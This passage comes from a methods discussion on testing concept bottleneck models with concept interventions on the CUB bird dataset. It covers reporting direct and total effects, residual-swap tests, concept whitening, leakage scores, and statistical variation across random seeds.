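For the reasons given earlier, the experimenter should change mutually exclusive concepts, such as bill shapes, together and leave some of the other concepts unknown. The second head would have to learn from true labels with the same concepts hidden. Otherwise, the warranted effect of "black bill" could come out as zero because the other 111 labels already identify the class.

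The report should give results for true and false values separately, so that readers can identify a model that responds only to true values. For each pair, it should also give the number of images in which the concept is present and the effect within those images, because an average over all images hides the effects of rare concepts.

Models that link their concepts need two figures, the direct effect of a correction with every other activation held fixed and the total effect after the correction has spread to the linked concepts. A stochastic CBM could have a weak direct effect for "blue crown" but a strong total effect through "blue forehead", which a birdwatcher might find acceptable. For models with a residual channel, the experimenter can repeat the test with the residual from a different bird. If the predicted class follows the residual rather than the concept, the concept has little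 control, however well the model responds to true corrections.

With concept whitening, the experimenter must also decide how to set a concept to "present", because each axis is a feature map rather than a single number. One option is to copy the whole map from an image that contains the concept. The experimenter should then check what else the copied map changes, since an airplane axis can also encode some information about the sky.

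Leakage scores are still useful alongside such a table because they help explain why a concept has too little effect. If "black bill" has too little effect and the activation for "long tail" has a high CTL, the "long tail" activation may carry the missing influence. If no activation leaks, the cause may be a sparse head or a concept that the encoder could never detect.

The warranted effects are also estimates, and CUB has only about 29 test photographs per species. With 22,400 concept-class pairs, some large differences will appear by chance. Training several models and several reference heads from different random starting points would show which shortfalls persist. If only a handful of training birds have a concept, the reference heads' estimates of its effect may differ from one another by more than the model's effect differs from any of them.
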